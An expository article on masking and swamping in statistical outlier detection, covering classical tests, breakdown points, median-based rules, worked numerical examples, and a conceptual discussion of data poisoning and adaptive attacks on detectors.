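# Masking and Swamping in Outlier Detection, and Adaptive Attacks on Detectors

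## Masking, swamping and adaptive attacks: the basic ideas

Outlier detection is the search for data points that differ so much from the rest that they probably have a different origin. Ben-Gal (2005), in *Outlier Detection*, lists credit card fraud, clinical trials, voting irregularities and network intrusion among the applications. A detector needs an estimate of what normal data look like, and often has to make it from data that already contain outliers. This can lead to masking, where the detector misses an outlier because other outliers are present, or swamping, where it flags a normal point because outliers are present.

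Faulty instruments and typing mistakes can cause masking and swamping by accident. An attacker can cause them deliberately by planting bad points in the data the detector learns from, which security researchers call poisoning. Other attackers alter only the item the detector is about to evaluate. Either kind of attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it using knowledge of the defence.

### The parts of a detector

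A detector has three parts. It uses reference data to estimate what is normal, a score to measure how unusual a point is relative to that estimate, and a threshold, which is the score above which it flags a point.

The classical rule for detecting outliers in a single variable scores each point by its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the points spread around their mean. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives 2.5 as an example of a threshold for this score. Analysts very often compute the mean and standard deviation from the same sample they are scoring, so any outlier in the sample affects the values used to score it.

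Whether a point is an outlier is a separate question from whether a detector flags it. Ben-Gal quotes Douglas Hawkins, who in 1980 defined an outlier as an observation so deviant that one suspects a different mechanism generated it. A detector cannot observe which mechanism generated a point. Costa and Hennig (2026), in *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data*, use a more workable convention. They choose a reference distribution for the normal points and call a point an outlier if it falls in a region where that distribution rarely puts anything. The threshold is the edge of that region. A few normal points will fall beyond it by chance, and the analyst decides how many to tolerate. For a sample of 100 normal points to have only a 5% chance of producing any flags, each point can have only about a 0.0005 chance of being flagged.

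A point's score can therefore disagree with its origin. Masking occurs when other points in the data cause an outlier to score low, and swamping occurs when they cause a normal point to score high.

### What happens after a deletion

Ben-Gal gives definitions of masking and swamping, taken from earlier work by Acuna and Rodriguez, that an analyst can check by deleting observations. One outlier masks a second if the second shows up as an outlier only after the analyst deletes the first. One outlier swamps another observation if that observation looks like an outlier only while the first is present. Ben-Gal calls these definitions "not mathematically rigorous", and they leave some cases open, but they are the clearest introduction to the subject.

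Suppose a sample contains the values 2, 5, 6, 7, 11 and 11, where the first four come from the normal population and a faulty instrument produced both 11s. The threshold is 1.4. It has to be low because no score of this kind can exceed 5/√6, about 2.04, in a sample of six, so a threshold of 2.5 would never flag anything.

| Sample | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of the 2 | Score of an 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
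| 2, 5, 6, 7, 11, 11 | 7.0 | 3.52 | 1.42 (flagged) | 1.14 |
| 2, 5, 6, 7, 11 | 6.2 | 3.27 | 1.28 | 1.47 (flagged) |
| 2, 5, 6, 7 | 5.0 | 2.16 | 1.39 | none left |

With all six values present, the rule flags the 2, which is normal, and passes both 11s, which are outliers. If one 11 is removed, the other's score rises above the threshold and the 2's score falls below it. So each 11 was masking the other, and together they were swamping the 2.

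The two 11s raise the mean from 5 to 7, so each lies 4 units from the mean of the full sample, although it lies 6 units from the mean of the normal values. They also raise the standard deviation from 2.16 to 3.52, which lowers the score for any given distance. Against the four normal values alone, an 11 would score 2.78. The 2 is now 5 units from the mean instead of 3, which is enough to raise its score slightly despite the larger standard deviation.

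Moving the outliers farther out removes the swamping in this sample but not the masking. Replacing both 11s with 20s raises the mean to 10 and the standard deviation to 7.92. The 20s still pass, with a score of 1.26, but the score of the 2 falls to 1.01, so it is no longer falsely flagged. On a single variable, outliers that pull the mean away from a normal point also increase the standard deviation, and the second effect is usually larger. Swamping occurs more easily when the detector fits a line or a cloud in several dimensions, because a few outliers can then tilt the fit away from normal points as well as widen it.

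The standard setting for masking and swamping is regression, the fitting of a line or surface to data. Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*, describe how outliers can pull an ordinary least-squares fit so strongly toward themselves that the residuals, the distances of the points from the fit, no longer reveal them, while some regular values come to look outlying. *Precision Profile Weighted Deming Regression for Methods Comparison* (2025), which concerns the comparison of two measurement methods, gives an example of both effects in 100 cases, two of them planted outliers. A search for the most suspicious cases picked out one planted outlier first, then two valid cases (numbers 44 and 74, with scaled residuals of 3.26 and 3.12), then the other planted outlier (number 1, at 2.51). A second pass put the valid cases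 back, and a fit to the 98 retained cases clearly exposed both planted outliers.

Deleting one point at a time does not always reveal masking. If a third 11 is added to the small sample above, deleting any one of the three only brings back the original six values, in which the other two 11s still pass. Several outliers can mask each other without any single one being responsible, and the analyst has to delete the group to see it. Masking is generally worse when outliers are clustered. In the simulations of *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), it was more of a problem when the large observations were close together than when they were spread out. Statisticians use breakdown points to express exactly how large a group has to be before it can hide an outlier of any size.

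The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the two effects another way. Its *Grubbs Test* page, a guide to a common test for a single outlier, links masking to testing for too few outliers and swamping to testing for too many. If a sample holds two outliers and the test looks for one, the second outlier stays in the reference data and can distort the test statistic so much that the test flags nothing. If the sample holds one outlier and the test looks for two, the real outlier can cause the test to flag a normal neighbouring point as well. The deletion definitions cover both situations.

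### Missed outliers and false alarms with other causes

Many detector errors involve neither masking nor swamping. For example, a detector can miss an outlier even when it is the only one in the sample. Rousseeuw and Hubert take five measurements of a length, 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, and misplace a decimal point so that the fourth becomes 63.1. The mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is then only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, well short of the cutoff of 2.5. Moving the decimal point further would not make the error detectable, since 1.79 is the highest score any point can have in a sample of five.

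Rousseeuw and Hubert use "masking effect" for any fit so distorted by outliers that it fails to reveal them, which includes a lone outlier that distorts the fit enough to go undetected. Under the deletion definition, the lone outlier is not a case of masking, because there is no second outlier to delete. The distinction is small, since both cases have the same weakness (a mean and standard deviation that a few points can control) and the same cure. But it matters for diagnosis, because an analyst who finds no cluster of outliers has not shown that the sample is clean.

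The most ordinary false alarms are the ones the threshold allows for, like the 5% in Costa and Hennig's calculation. Others come from a wrong assumption about the shape of the regular data. The boxplot, a common graphical rule, places its limits the same distance above and below the middle of the data, and Rousseeuw and Hubert point out that it typically flags many regular points when the data are lopsided. NIST warns that the Grubbs test assumes roughly normal (bell-shaped) data and that, without this, it may be detecting the shape of the data rather than an outlier.

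The way a detector computes its scores can also guarantee false alarms. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) describes a score that ranks samples within separate slices of the data. Every slice has a top-ranked sample, so even a slice with no errors yields one record that looks highly suspicious. In systems that run for months, normal behaviour changes. Zohrevand and Glässer's review of false alarms in intrusion detection, *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (2019), lists such drift among the causes of error, along with noisy data and rare periodic patterns that a model of normal behaviour has failed to learn. They add that even a slightly mistuned threshold can cause a flood of alarms or routinely let attacks through.

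In all of these cases, the test is to remove the suspected outliers, repeat the estimation, and check whether the classification of the point in question changes. If it does, other outliers were responsible for the original classification. If a false alarm persists when the reference data are clean, something other than outliers in that data caused it.

However, the analyst seldom knows which points to remove. *Outliagnostics* (Pham and Dang, 2019) automates the search for two-variable data by removing isolated points one by one and recomputing a score for the whole scatterplot each time. Removing a point can change the threshold as well as the scores. When Pham and Dang let the threshold change, removing an obvious outlier raised the plot's score from 0.21 to 0.26, when it should have lowered it. They therefore kept the original threshold throughout, as the small sample above does with its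 threshold of 1.4.

### Where an attacker can act

Everything described so far could happen by accident. An attacker can intervene at two points, and the same small numbers illustrate how different they are.

Suppose a detector has the reference data 2, 5, 6 and 7, and the threshold is again 1.4. The detector passes any value from just under 2 to just over 8. An attacker wants it to pass an item that measures 11.

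One option is to alter the reference data before anyone fits the detector. If the attacker adds two values of 11, the upper limit moves from about 8.0 to about 11.9, and the attacker's item passes with a score of 1.14. This is poisoning, and it exploits masking, since the detector would catch the item if the two planted values were deleted. The planted values also swamp the legitimate value of 2, which now falls outside the limits. An attacker might want that too, if the aim is to overwhelm the operators with false alarms.

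The attacker can instead leave the reference data alone and change the item. If the attacker can make it measure 8 while it still does the intended harm, it scores 1.39 and passes. The reference data contains no planted points, so the detector's estimates are undistorted and cleaning the data would not help. This is not masking, although it also lets a bad item go unflagged.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), makes the same distinction for machine learning in general. It separates training-stage attacks, in which the attacker controls part of the data the model learns from, from deployment-stage attacks, in which the attacker modifies the inputs to a finished model. These modified inputs are called adversarial inputs (the taxonomy says "adversarial examples"), and they closely resemble the originals but make the model give a wrong output.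 In one case the taxonomy reports, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a vision system misread the signs.

Some attacks use both the training data and the inputs to be scored. In what the taxonomy calls backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to the inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The distinction is also less clear when a detector keeps learning from its inputs. Zohrevand and Glässer describe an attacker who knows that a detector keeps updating its threshold and feeds it false data. Each item is mild enough to pass when scored, but different enough to shift the threshold slightly once the detector uses it as reference data. After enough of these items, a real attack passes too.

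That attack is adaptive because the attacker knows the update rule and uses it. The term refers to the use of such knowledge at either stage. It comes up most often with adversarial inputs, because one popular defence places a detector beside the model to catch them. An attacker who ignores the detector looks only for an input that makes the model err, and the detector may well catch it. An adaptive attacker looks for one that also scores below the detector's threshold. Testing a detector only against attackers who ignore it is therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch adaptive ones.

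### Gradient masking

Research on adversarial inputs uses "masking" in a different sense. Many attackers decide how to alter an input by using the gradient, which measures how the model's output would respond to small changes in each part of the input. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker, for instance by adding a step that has no meaningful gradient. The defence may block only this way of finding inputs that fool the model, leaving the model as easy to fool as before. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who got past such defences by substituting an approximate gradient for the missing one.

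Masking among outliers is a fault in a detector's estimates, whereas gradient masking is an obstacle to an attacker's search. Gradient masking involves neither the reference data nor one outlier hiding another, and it can occur in a model that has never been given an outlier and has no detector attached.

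## Tests on one variable: why two outliers can hide each other

In 1935, William R. Thompson published a rule for rejecting outlying observations. Most earlier rules assumed that the analyst knew the standard deviation of the normal population. Thompson's rule used the sample's own standard deviation and still controlled the rate of false rejections exactly. In 1936, Pearson and Chandra Sekar showed in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and a Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations* that the rule can fail completely when a sample contains more than one outlier.

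Thompson used the classical score, τ = (x − x̄)/s, where x̄ is the sample mean and s is the standard deviation. To compute s, he divided the sum of squared deviations by N, the number of observations, whereas most modern software divides by N − 1. The analyst chooses φ, the average number of points per sample that the rule will reject when every point is normal, and looks up the threshold in Thompson's tables. With φ = 0.10, the rule wrongly rejects an average of one point in every ten clean samples, whatever the sample size.

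Pearson and Chandra Sekar drew up five small samples, four with 10 observations and one with 15, that all seemed on inspection to contain outliers. At φ = 0.10 the criterion flagged a point in only one of them, where a single value lay far from the rest.

### A ceiling on the score

Simple algebra explains the failure. Suppose a sample of N points has k outliers at the same distant value, a, and the other N − k points at 0.

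- The mean is ka/N, so each outlier lies (N − k)a/N from the mean.
- The variance, with divisor N, is k(N − k)a²/N².
- Dividing the outlier's deviation by the square root of the variance gives a score of √((N − k)/k).

The distance a cancels out because moving the outliers farther away increases their deviation from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. In real data the normal points also vary, which adds to the standard deviation and keeps the outliers' scores below this limit, though the scores approach it as the outliers move away. The limit holds for any arrangement of the data, because the scores in a sample sum to zero and their squares sum to N, so k points on the same side of the mean cannot all score above √((N − k)/k).

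For a sample of 20 and a threshold of 3, the limits are as follows.

| Outliers at one distant value | Limit, divisor N | Limit, divisor N − 1 | Can the rule flag them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.36 | 4.25 | Yes, if far enough away |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.92 | No |
| 3 | 2.38 | 2.32 | No |

Two coincident outliers could score at most 3, and only if the other 18 observations were identical, so they could not exceed the threshold. Three coincident outliers would score well below it. Yet if the analyst deleted one of the two coincident outliers, the other could score up to √18, about 4.24, in the remaining sample of 19.

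When two outliers lie at different distances, the farther one can mask the nearer one without being masked itself. Suppose one lies at 10 and another at 1,000, with the other 18 points at 0. The outlier at 1,000 scores close to 4.36, and the rule flags it. The one at 10 scores close to zero because the mean has moved past it. Deleting the flagged point exposes the other outlier.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, found the ceiling in data on more than 600,000 drives from backup storage systems. These systems group their disks in sets of 14, and a set survives two disk failures but loses data at the third, so it matters to find every failing disk. When Chamness and Traylor scored each disk's workload against the other disks in its set, no score exceeded 3.474. This is the highest score any single point can have in a sample of 14 with divisor N − 1, since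 13/√14 = 3.474, though the team that supplied the data had suggested a physical limit on the disks. If two disks in a set have the same abnormal workload, the ceiling drops to 2.36, and with three it drops to 1.85.

Their general formula is √((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk)), which is the limit derived above adjusted for the other divisor. They state it as a bound on every score in a sample with k outliers, but their proof assumes that all k outliers are equal, and the example with 10 and 1,000 shows that the bound fails without that condition. They also use the formula to calculate that a sample needs at least 55 observations for up to five outliers to be able to reach a score of 4. The figure of 55 appears to be a slip, because their equation gives 86.

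The limit depends on the share of outliers, k/N, so a larger sample raises it only if the number of outliers does not grow with the sample. Pearson and Chandra Sekar worked out how large a sample Thompson's criterion needs to reject a given number of points. At φ = 0.10, it can never reject more than one point in a sample smaller than 11, more than two in a sample smaller than 22, or more than three in a sample smaller than 32.

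Those figures come from the arrangement most favourable to the criterion, in which outliers lie on both sides of the mean. Two outliers at equal distances on opposite sides do not move the mean, and each can score up to √(N/2). For N = 10 that is 2.236, below the threshold of 2.295. For N = 11 it is 2.345, just above the threshold of 2.343. Two coincident outliers on the same side pull the mean toward them and can score only up to √((N − 2)/2), so the criterion flags neither in samples of up to 14. The figures also assume that all the remaining points are identical, and Pearson and Chandra Sekar point out that realistic samples have to be larger still. They warn that the criterion may be quite ineffective against several outliers in samples of up to 30 or 40.

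The ceiling exists only because the outliers contribute to the standard deviation that the rule divides by. An analyst with an independent estimate of the standard deviation, for example from long experience with the same instrument, can divide by that instead, and an outlier's score then has no upper limit. NIST's statistical software offers this option for the Grubbs test, with different critical values. Without such an estimate, an analyst can replace the mean and standard deviation with the median and the median absolute deviation, which a small group of outliers cannot control. The classical tests are instead designed to allow for the number of outliers.

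### Testing for the wrong number

The statistic of the Grubbs test for a single outlier is G = max|Yᵢ − Ȳ|/s, the largest score in the sample regardless of sign, with divisor N − 1. The test rejects the hypothesis that the sample is clean if G exceeds

(N − 1)/√N × √(t²/(N − 2 + t²)),

where t is the upper α/(2N) point of Student's t distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom, and α is the significance level, the accepted chance of flagging anything in a clean sample. A one-sided version uses α/N. Apart from the divisor, this is Thompson's criterion applied to the most extreme point, and the same ceiling limits it.

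NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* applies the one-sided version of the test to eight mass spectrometer measurements of a uranium isotope. Seven of them lie between 199.31 and 202.18, and the eighth is 245.57. G is 2.469 and the critical value at the 5% level is 2.032, so the test flags the eighth measurement. If the instrument had produced 245.57 twice, the critical value for nine measurements would be 2.11, but G would fall to 1.76. The test would then flag nothing, even though there would be stronger evidence that something was wrong.

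The Tietjen-Moore test allows for several outliers, but the analyst has to state exactly how many. To test the k largest values, it removes them and compares the spread of what is left with the spread of the full sample:

L_k = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ_k)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

The sum in the numerator runs over the n − k remaining points, and ȳ_k is their mean. A version called E_k removes the k points farthest from the mean in either direction. A small ratio means the removed points accounted for most of the spread. The critical values come from simulation, and the test flags either all k points or none.

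The nine uranium measurements illustrate what happens when k is wrong.

| k | Points removed | L_k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one 245.57 | 0.56 | nothing flagged |
| 2 | both 245.57s | 0.0028 | both outliers flagged |
| 3 | both 245.57s and 202.18 | 0.0021 | both outliers and one normal point flagged |

With k = 1, the second outlier remains in the numerator and keeps the ratio high, so the two outliers mask each other. With k = 3, removing the two real outliers is enough to make the ratio tiny, so the test also wrongly flags 202.18 as an outlier, which is swamping.

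In real data, it can be unclear whether swamping has occurred. NIST's *Tietjen-Moore Test for Outliers* uses 15 measurements of the planet Venus, in which the two most extreme values are −1.40 and 1.01. For k = 2, E_k is 0.292, below the critical value of 0.317, so the test declares both values outliers. But if the analyst removes −1.40 and applies the Grubbs test to the other 14, the statistic for 1.01 is 2.22, below the two-sided critical value of about 2.51, so 1.01 is no longer declared an outlier. If 1.01 is a normal measurement, the first test swamped it, but the analyst cannot tell from the data alone whether it is. NIST's software guide, *Tietjen-Moore Test*, recommends plotting the data to choose k.

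Swamping can also occur when a test chooses the number of outliers itself. Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius (2019), in *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models*, simulated a statistic due to Hawkins that adds up the k largest standardised deviations, scales the sum, and tries every k up to a limit, which they set at five. They planted tightly clustered outliers in samples of 100 and repeated each simulation 100,000 times. With a single distant outlier, the method found it but also rejected an average of 3.99 normal points. The real outlier's large deviation is in the sum for every k, which keeps the total high enough for the test to reject the points with the next largest deviations too. With three distant outliers, it rejected two normal points on average and found only two of the three outliers. Even with five outliers, equal to the limit, it missed about one.

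No single test suits every arrangement of outliers. Pearson and Chandra Sekar suggested that an analyst expecting two outliers on the same side could compare the average of the two most extreme points with the overall mean. That test would be useless for two outliers on opposite sides, because they would cancel out in the average. An analyst who chooses the test after looking at the data will reject clean samples more often than the significance level suggests, because almost any sample has some feature that looks exceptional after a search.

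### Inward and outward testing

The obvious way to avoid specifying k is to test for one outlier, remove it if the test finds one, and repeat until the test finds no more. This is called inward testing because the analyst starts with the most extreme point and works toward the centre. It can fail at the first step, when the sample still contains every outlier. Pearson and Chandra Sekar considered repeating Thompson's criterion in this way and observed that the first test may find nothing, even when there are obvious outliers. Velasco, Guevara and Verma (2000) found the same weakness when they compared fourteen tests on US Geological Survey data for geochemical reference materials. Repeated tests for a single outlier suffered from masking and performed worse than tests of two, three or four values at once.

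Outward testing works in the other direction. The analyst chooses the largest number of outliers to consider, r, and sets aside the r most extreme points. The remaining points, called the core, should contain no outliers. The analyst then tests the least extreme of the points set aside against the core. If the test rejects it, all r points count as outliers. Otherwise that point rejoins the core and the analyst tests the next least extreme point. Masking can still occur if there are more than r outliers, because the core then includes some of them from the start.

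The best-known outward procedure is Bernard Rosner's generalised extreme Studentized deviate test, usually called generalised ESD. Caroni-Richardson, in *Multivariate Statistical Outliers*, points out that Rosner's procedures calculate their statistics inward but make their decisions outward. The calculation starts with the Grubbs statistic for the full sample, R₁. The analyst then removes the most extreme point whatever the result, recomputes the mean and standard deviation, and obtains R₂ from the remaining points, continuing up to R_r. Each Rᵢ has a critical value

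λᵢ = (n − i) t / √((n − i − 1 + t²)(n − i + 1)),

where t is the upper α/(2(n − i + 1)) point of the t distribution with n − i − 1 degrees of freedom. The number of outliers is the largest i for which Rᵢ exceeds λᵢ. A statistic that misses its critical value does not end the test, because a later one can overrule it.

NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* works through Rosner's example of 54 observations, with r = 10 and a 5% significance level. The first four steps are below, with the mean and standard deviation added.

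| i | Most extreme point | Mean | Standard deviation | Rᵢ | λᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.01 | 2.32 | 1.18 | 3.118 | 3.158 |
| 2 | 5.42 | 2.25 | 1.08 | 2.942 | 3.151 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 2.19 | 0.99 | 3.179 | 3.143 |
| 4 | 4.64 | 2.13 | 0.89 | 2.810 | 3.136 |

R₁ and R₂ are below their critical values, R₃ exceeds its own, and none of R₄ to R₁₀ does, so the test identifies three outliers: 6.01, 5.42 and 5.34. Repeated Grubbs tests would have stopped at the first step and found none. The value 5.34 is the least extreme of the three but has the highest score, because the other two have been removed by then and no longer inflate the standard deviation. Three coincident outliers in a sample of 54 could score up to 4.08, so the ceiling does not cause the masking here, which occurs at scores well below it.

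In this example, the difference from repeated Grubbs tests comes entirely from the rule for stopping. NIST attributes it partly to an adjustment of the critical values, but the formulas it gives for the two tests are identical once the analyst substitutes the reduced sample size, n − i + 1, for N.

The result still depends on the choice of r. With r = 2, the procedure would never have calculated R₃ and would have found no outliers, so r has to be set generously. R₃ also exceeds its critical value only narrowly, 3.179 against 3.143.

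Caroni-Richardson describes a dispute about which errors such a procedure should control. Rosner's first version, from the 1970s, set its critical values to limit the chance of declaring any outlier in a clean sample. Hawkins objected that this gives no protection against swamping, or declaring too many outliers, when some are present. He wanted the chance of declaring more outliers than there are to be the same whether the true number is zero, one or several.

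### How the procedures compare in simulation

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* compares these approaches on simulated data, separating the effects of one outlier, dispersed outliers and clustered outliers. The points that are not outliers follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the bell curve, so the percentages do not apply to the Grubbs or Rosner tests.

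One set of simulations examined block tests, which, like the Tietjen-Moore test, flag either a fixed number of points or none. Each sample had 30 points, including one or five outliers, and the block sizes ranged from one to ten. Swamping was widespread. Even with a single large outlier, the tests still rejected blocks that contained several normal points. Statistics that add up the suspected points overcame masking at smaller block sizes than statistics that use only the largest point or the gaps between points. The rejection rate also fell slowly once the block exceeded the true number of outliers, so trying several block sizes and keeping the most significant result is not a reliable way to count outliers.

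Another set of simulations compared sequential tests on samples of 50, with 5,000 repetitions and a 10% significance level. The inward test compared each point with the sum of all but the ten largest values, so that outliers would not inflate that sum. The outward test started with up to ten suspected outliers and compared each with the sum of itself and all smaller values. The block test was given the true number of outliers, an advantage over the others. The table gives the share of samples in which each test flagged any points and, for the sequential tests, the median number of outliers declared in those samples.

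| Outliers in the sample | Inward | Outward | Block, true number known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% (1 point) | 11% (6 points) | 10% |
| One, near 7 | 64% (1 point) | 30% (3 points) | 69% |
| Five, dispersed | 95% (7 points) | 96% (6 points) | 98% |
| Five, clustered near 5 | 4% (9 points) | 91% (7 points) | 38% |

The outward test did poorly with a single outlier because it consists of up to ten separate tests, any of which can raise a false alarm. Each had to use a significance level of about 1.8% to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10%. The inward test raises a false alarm only if it rejects the most extreme point, so it could use the full 10%. When the outward test did raise a false alarm in clean data, it typically flagged six points at once.

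With clustered outliers the ranking reversed. The inward test's detection rate was 4%, probably because a value near 5 is not unusual on its own. The largest of 50 points from this exponential distribution exceeds 5 about 29% of the time. Masking is a less likely cause, since the test had already excluded the ten largest values from its scale estimate. Five values near 5 are very unusual together, and the outward test detects this because it checks whether the fifth-largest point is too large for its rank. An inward test checks only the largest point. An accurate scale estimate therefore removes the distortion that causes masking, but a test that examines one point at a time can still miss a group.

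The study also fitted a mixture model, which describes the data as an exponential population plus a bell-shaped cluster. The model detected the clustered outliers in 95% of samples, with a median count of five, but detected a single outlier in only 9%. Analysts should model a cluster if they have good reason to expect one, but allowing for ten outliers reduces power when they expect only an isolated error.

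### Dependence on the normal distribution

Like the Grubbs test, the Tietjen-Moore and generalised ESD tests assume normal data, so they too can wrongly flag values in a long tail as outliers. They have more opportunities to do so because they allow for several outliers. Pearson and Chandra Sekar noted that if the real alternative is a single population with a different shape, the analyst needs a test of normality rather than a test for outliers.

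In Rosner's example, NIST plotted the 54 observations against the values expected from a normal sample and judged the assumption of normality questionable. Masking does occur in the example, because the two largest values inflate the standard deviation enough to keep R₁ below its critical value. It is less certain that 5.34, 5.42 and 6.01 have a different origin from the rest, since a single population with a long upper tail could also produce them.

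Checking the distribution's shape first is sensible, but the check can easily miss a wrong assumption when the sample is small. The exponential study applied block tests for three outliers to clean samples of 30 from a distribution with a somewhat heavier tail than the tests assumed. At a nominal level of 10%, the tests gave false positives in 30% to 50% of samples. A powerful test designed to distinguish the two distributions missed the difference about half the time.

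## How many badly placed points make a detection rule fail

With a threshold of 3, the classical score can miss two coincident outliers in a sample of 20 but not in a sample of 100. Davies and Gather (1993), in *The identification of multiple outliers*, proposed a general measure of this weakness, the smallest share of outliers in the data that can make a rule fail completely when they lie in the worst possible places.

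### Outlier regions

Like Costa and Hennig, Davies and Gather define an outlier by its position rather than its origin. If the normal points follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the outlier region for a small probability α contains every value x with

|x − μ| > zσ,

where z is chosen so that a normal point has probability α of falling in the region. To allow for the sample size N, they set α = 1 − (1 − α̃)^(1/N), which gives a clean sample a probability α̃ of containing any outliers at all. With α̃ at 5%, the region begins 3.02σ from the mean for a sample of 20 and 3.47σ from it for a sample of 100. As Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius calculate, a clean sample then contains about 0.05 outliers on average, almost regardless of its size.

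The region depends on the true μ and σ, which the analyst does not know. A detection rule therefore has to estimate the region from the sample, and outliers can distort the estimate. A faulty reading that falls among the normal values is not an outlier under this definition, so a rule that does not flag it has not failed.

### Masking and swamping breakdown points

The masking breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of badly placed outliers that lets an arbitrarily extreme outlier go unflagged. The swamping breakdown point is the smallest share that makes the rule label a normal point as an arbitrarily extreme outlier.

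Schultze and Pawlitschko's *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures* gives a formal version, slightly adapted from Davies and Gather's. It adds k outliers to n fixed observations. The outlier region for probability β, written out(β), moves farther out as β shrinks.

- For masking, let β_M(k) be the lower limit of the values of β for which some placement of the k outliers leaves one of them unflagged even though it lies in out(β). If β_M(k) = 0, an outlier can go unflagged however extreme it is. With k_M as the smallest k for which this happens, the masking breakdown point is k_M/(n + k_M).
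- For swamping, let β_S(k) be the lower limit of the values of β for which some placement of the k outliers makes the rule assign a normal point to out(β). With k_S as the smallest k for which β_S(k) = 0, the swamping breakdown point is k_S/(n + k_S).

The masking and swamping breakdown points both assume the worst placement of the outliers. A masking breakdown point of 10% means that some arrangement of 10% outliers makes the rule fail, though many other arrangements of as many outliers may not. It therefore poorly predicts the effect of accidental errors, but is more relevant when an attacker can choose where the outliers go.

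A normal point counts as swamped only if the rule keeps flagging it however strict the analyst makes the threshold. Scoring slightly above the threshold is not enough, so a rule can have a high swamping breakdown point and still raise many ordinary false alarms.

In practice, the best possible value of either breakdown point is 1/2. Higher values are possible in theory, but once more than half the points in the sample are outliers, it makes little sense to call the minority normal.

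### Hiding one outlier and hiding all of them

If a rule flags any point more than c standard deviations from the mean, one very distant outlier can hide another, as the earlier example with outliers at 10 and 1,000 showed. Suppose one outlier lies at a, a second lies much farther out at b, and the other N − 2 points lie at 0. As b grows, the mean approaches b/N and the standard deviation approaches b√(N − 1)/N, so the distance from a to the mean approaches 1/√(N − 1) standard deviations, or about 0.1 in a sample of 100. However large a is, a large enough b will hide it. The masking breakdown point is therefore at most 2/N, which tends to zero as the sample grows.

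In a sample of 100 with c = 3, the second outlier hides the first once it lies about 3.1 times as far out, but the rule still flags the second.

Hiding every outlier takes more of them. When k outliers share one distant value, each scores at most √((N − k)/k), as the previous section derived. If ε = k/N is their share of the data, they all go unflagged when

√((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ c, which rearranges to ε ≥ 1/(1 + c²).

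For c = 3 the required share is 10%.

No other arrangement of very distant outliers can hide them all if they make up a smaller share of the data. To see why, suppose the outliers are so far away that the normal points are effectively all at 0.

1. Each of the N − k normal points deviates from the mean x̄ by −x̄. All deviations sum to zero, so the outliers' deviations sum to (N − k)x̄.
2. Let Q be the sum of the outliers' squared deviations. For a given total, k squared numbers have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal, so Q is at least (N − k)²x̄²/k.
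3. The normal points' squared deviations sum to (N − k)x̄², which is therefore at most kQ/(N − k).
4. Adding the two sums gives Ns² ≤ NQ/(N − k), where s is the standard deviation, so Q/s² is at least N − k.
5. The k outliers' squared scores therefore average at least (N − k)/k, and at least one outlier must score √((N − k)/k) or more.

Putting all the outliers at one value keeps every score down to that minimum. If half lie at a and half at −a, the required share rises to 1/c², or 11.1% for c = 3.

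A stricter threshold makes hiding easier. The required share is 13.8% for c = 2.5 but only 5.9% for c = 4. Large samples need strict thresholds to limit false alarms. If c follows the edge of Davies and Gather's outlier region, the share falls from about 7.7% in a sample of 100 to about 3.3% in a sample of a million.

### The same sample with the median

The median is the middle value of the sorted data. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the points from the median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it estimates the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. A median-based rule scores each point x as |x − median|/MAD.

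In this example, the 18 normal observations are the whole numbers from 41 to 58, and the added outliers are all at 1,000. The table shows each outlier's score under both rules. The last column shows the highest value that the median-based rule would pass with a threshold of 3.

| Outliers added | Share of data | Mean-based score | Median-based score | Upper limit of median-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
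| 1 | 5% | 4.24 | 128 | 72 |
| 2 | 10% | just under 3 | 128 | 73 |
| 6 | 25% | 1.73 | 107 | 79 |
| 12 | 40% | 1.22 | 53 | 109 |
| 17 | 49% | 1.03 | 37 | 134 |
| 18 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2,624 |

The mean-based rule fails with two outliers, which make up exactly the 10% that the formula predicts. The median-based rule flags all 17 outliers when they make up 49% of the data, but fails with 18.

As long as the outliers are a minority, the median falls among the normal values, between 41 and 58. More than half of the points then lie within 17 units of it, so the MAD cannot exceed 17 × 1.4826, or about 25. An outlier's score therefore grows without limit as it moves away. With 18 outliers, the median falls halfway between 58 and 1,000, and the MAD grows in proportion to the outliers' distance from the median, so their score would stay at 0.67 even if they moved to a million.

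Adding one more outlier, for a total of 19 points at 1,000, makes the median 1,000 and the MAD zero. This produces the most extreme form of swamping, in which every normal value has an infinite score and the outliers have scores of zero.

The median-based score also catches a lone outlier in a very small sample. In the five length measurements that Rousseeuw and Hubert use, the value with the misplaced decimal point scores only 1.79 under the classical rule but about 1,277 under the median-based one. They note, however, that the median is less efficient than the mean on clean bell-shaped data, so it varies more from sample to sample.

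Because of this variation, the threshold needs adjusting for sample size. Davies and Gather built a median-based rule from a suggestion by the statistician Frank Hampel. *Contextual Information Retrieval based on Algorithmic Information Theory and Statistical Outlier Detection* (2007) uses this kind of rule to select relevant documents, and sets the threshold so that the chance of flagging any point in a clean sample is a chosen value, such as 5%. No formula for that threshold exists, so the analyst finds it by simulating clean samples.

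### Tests on exponential data

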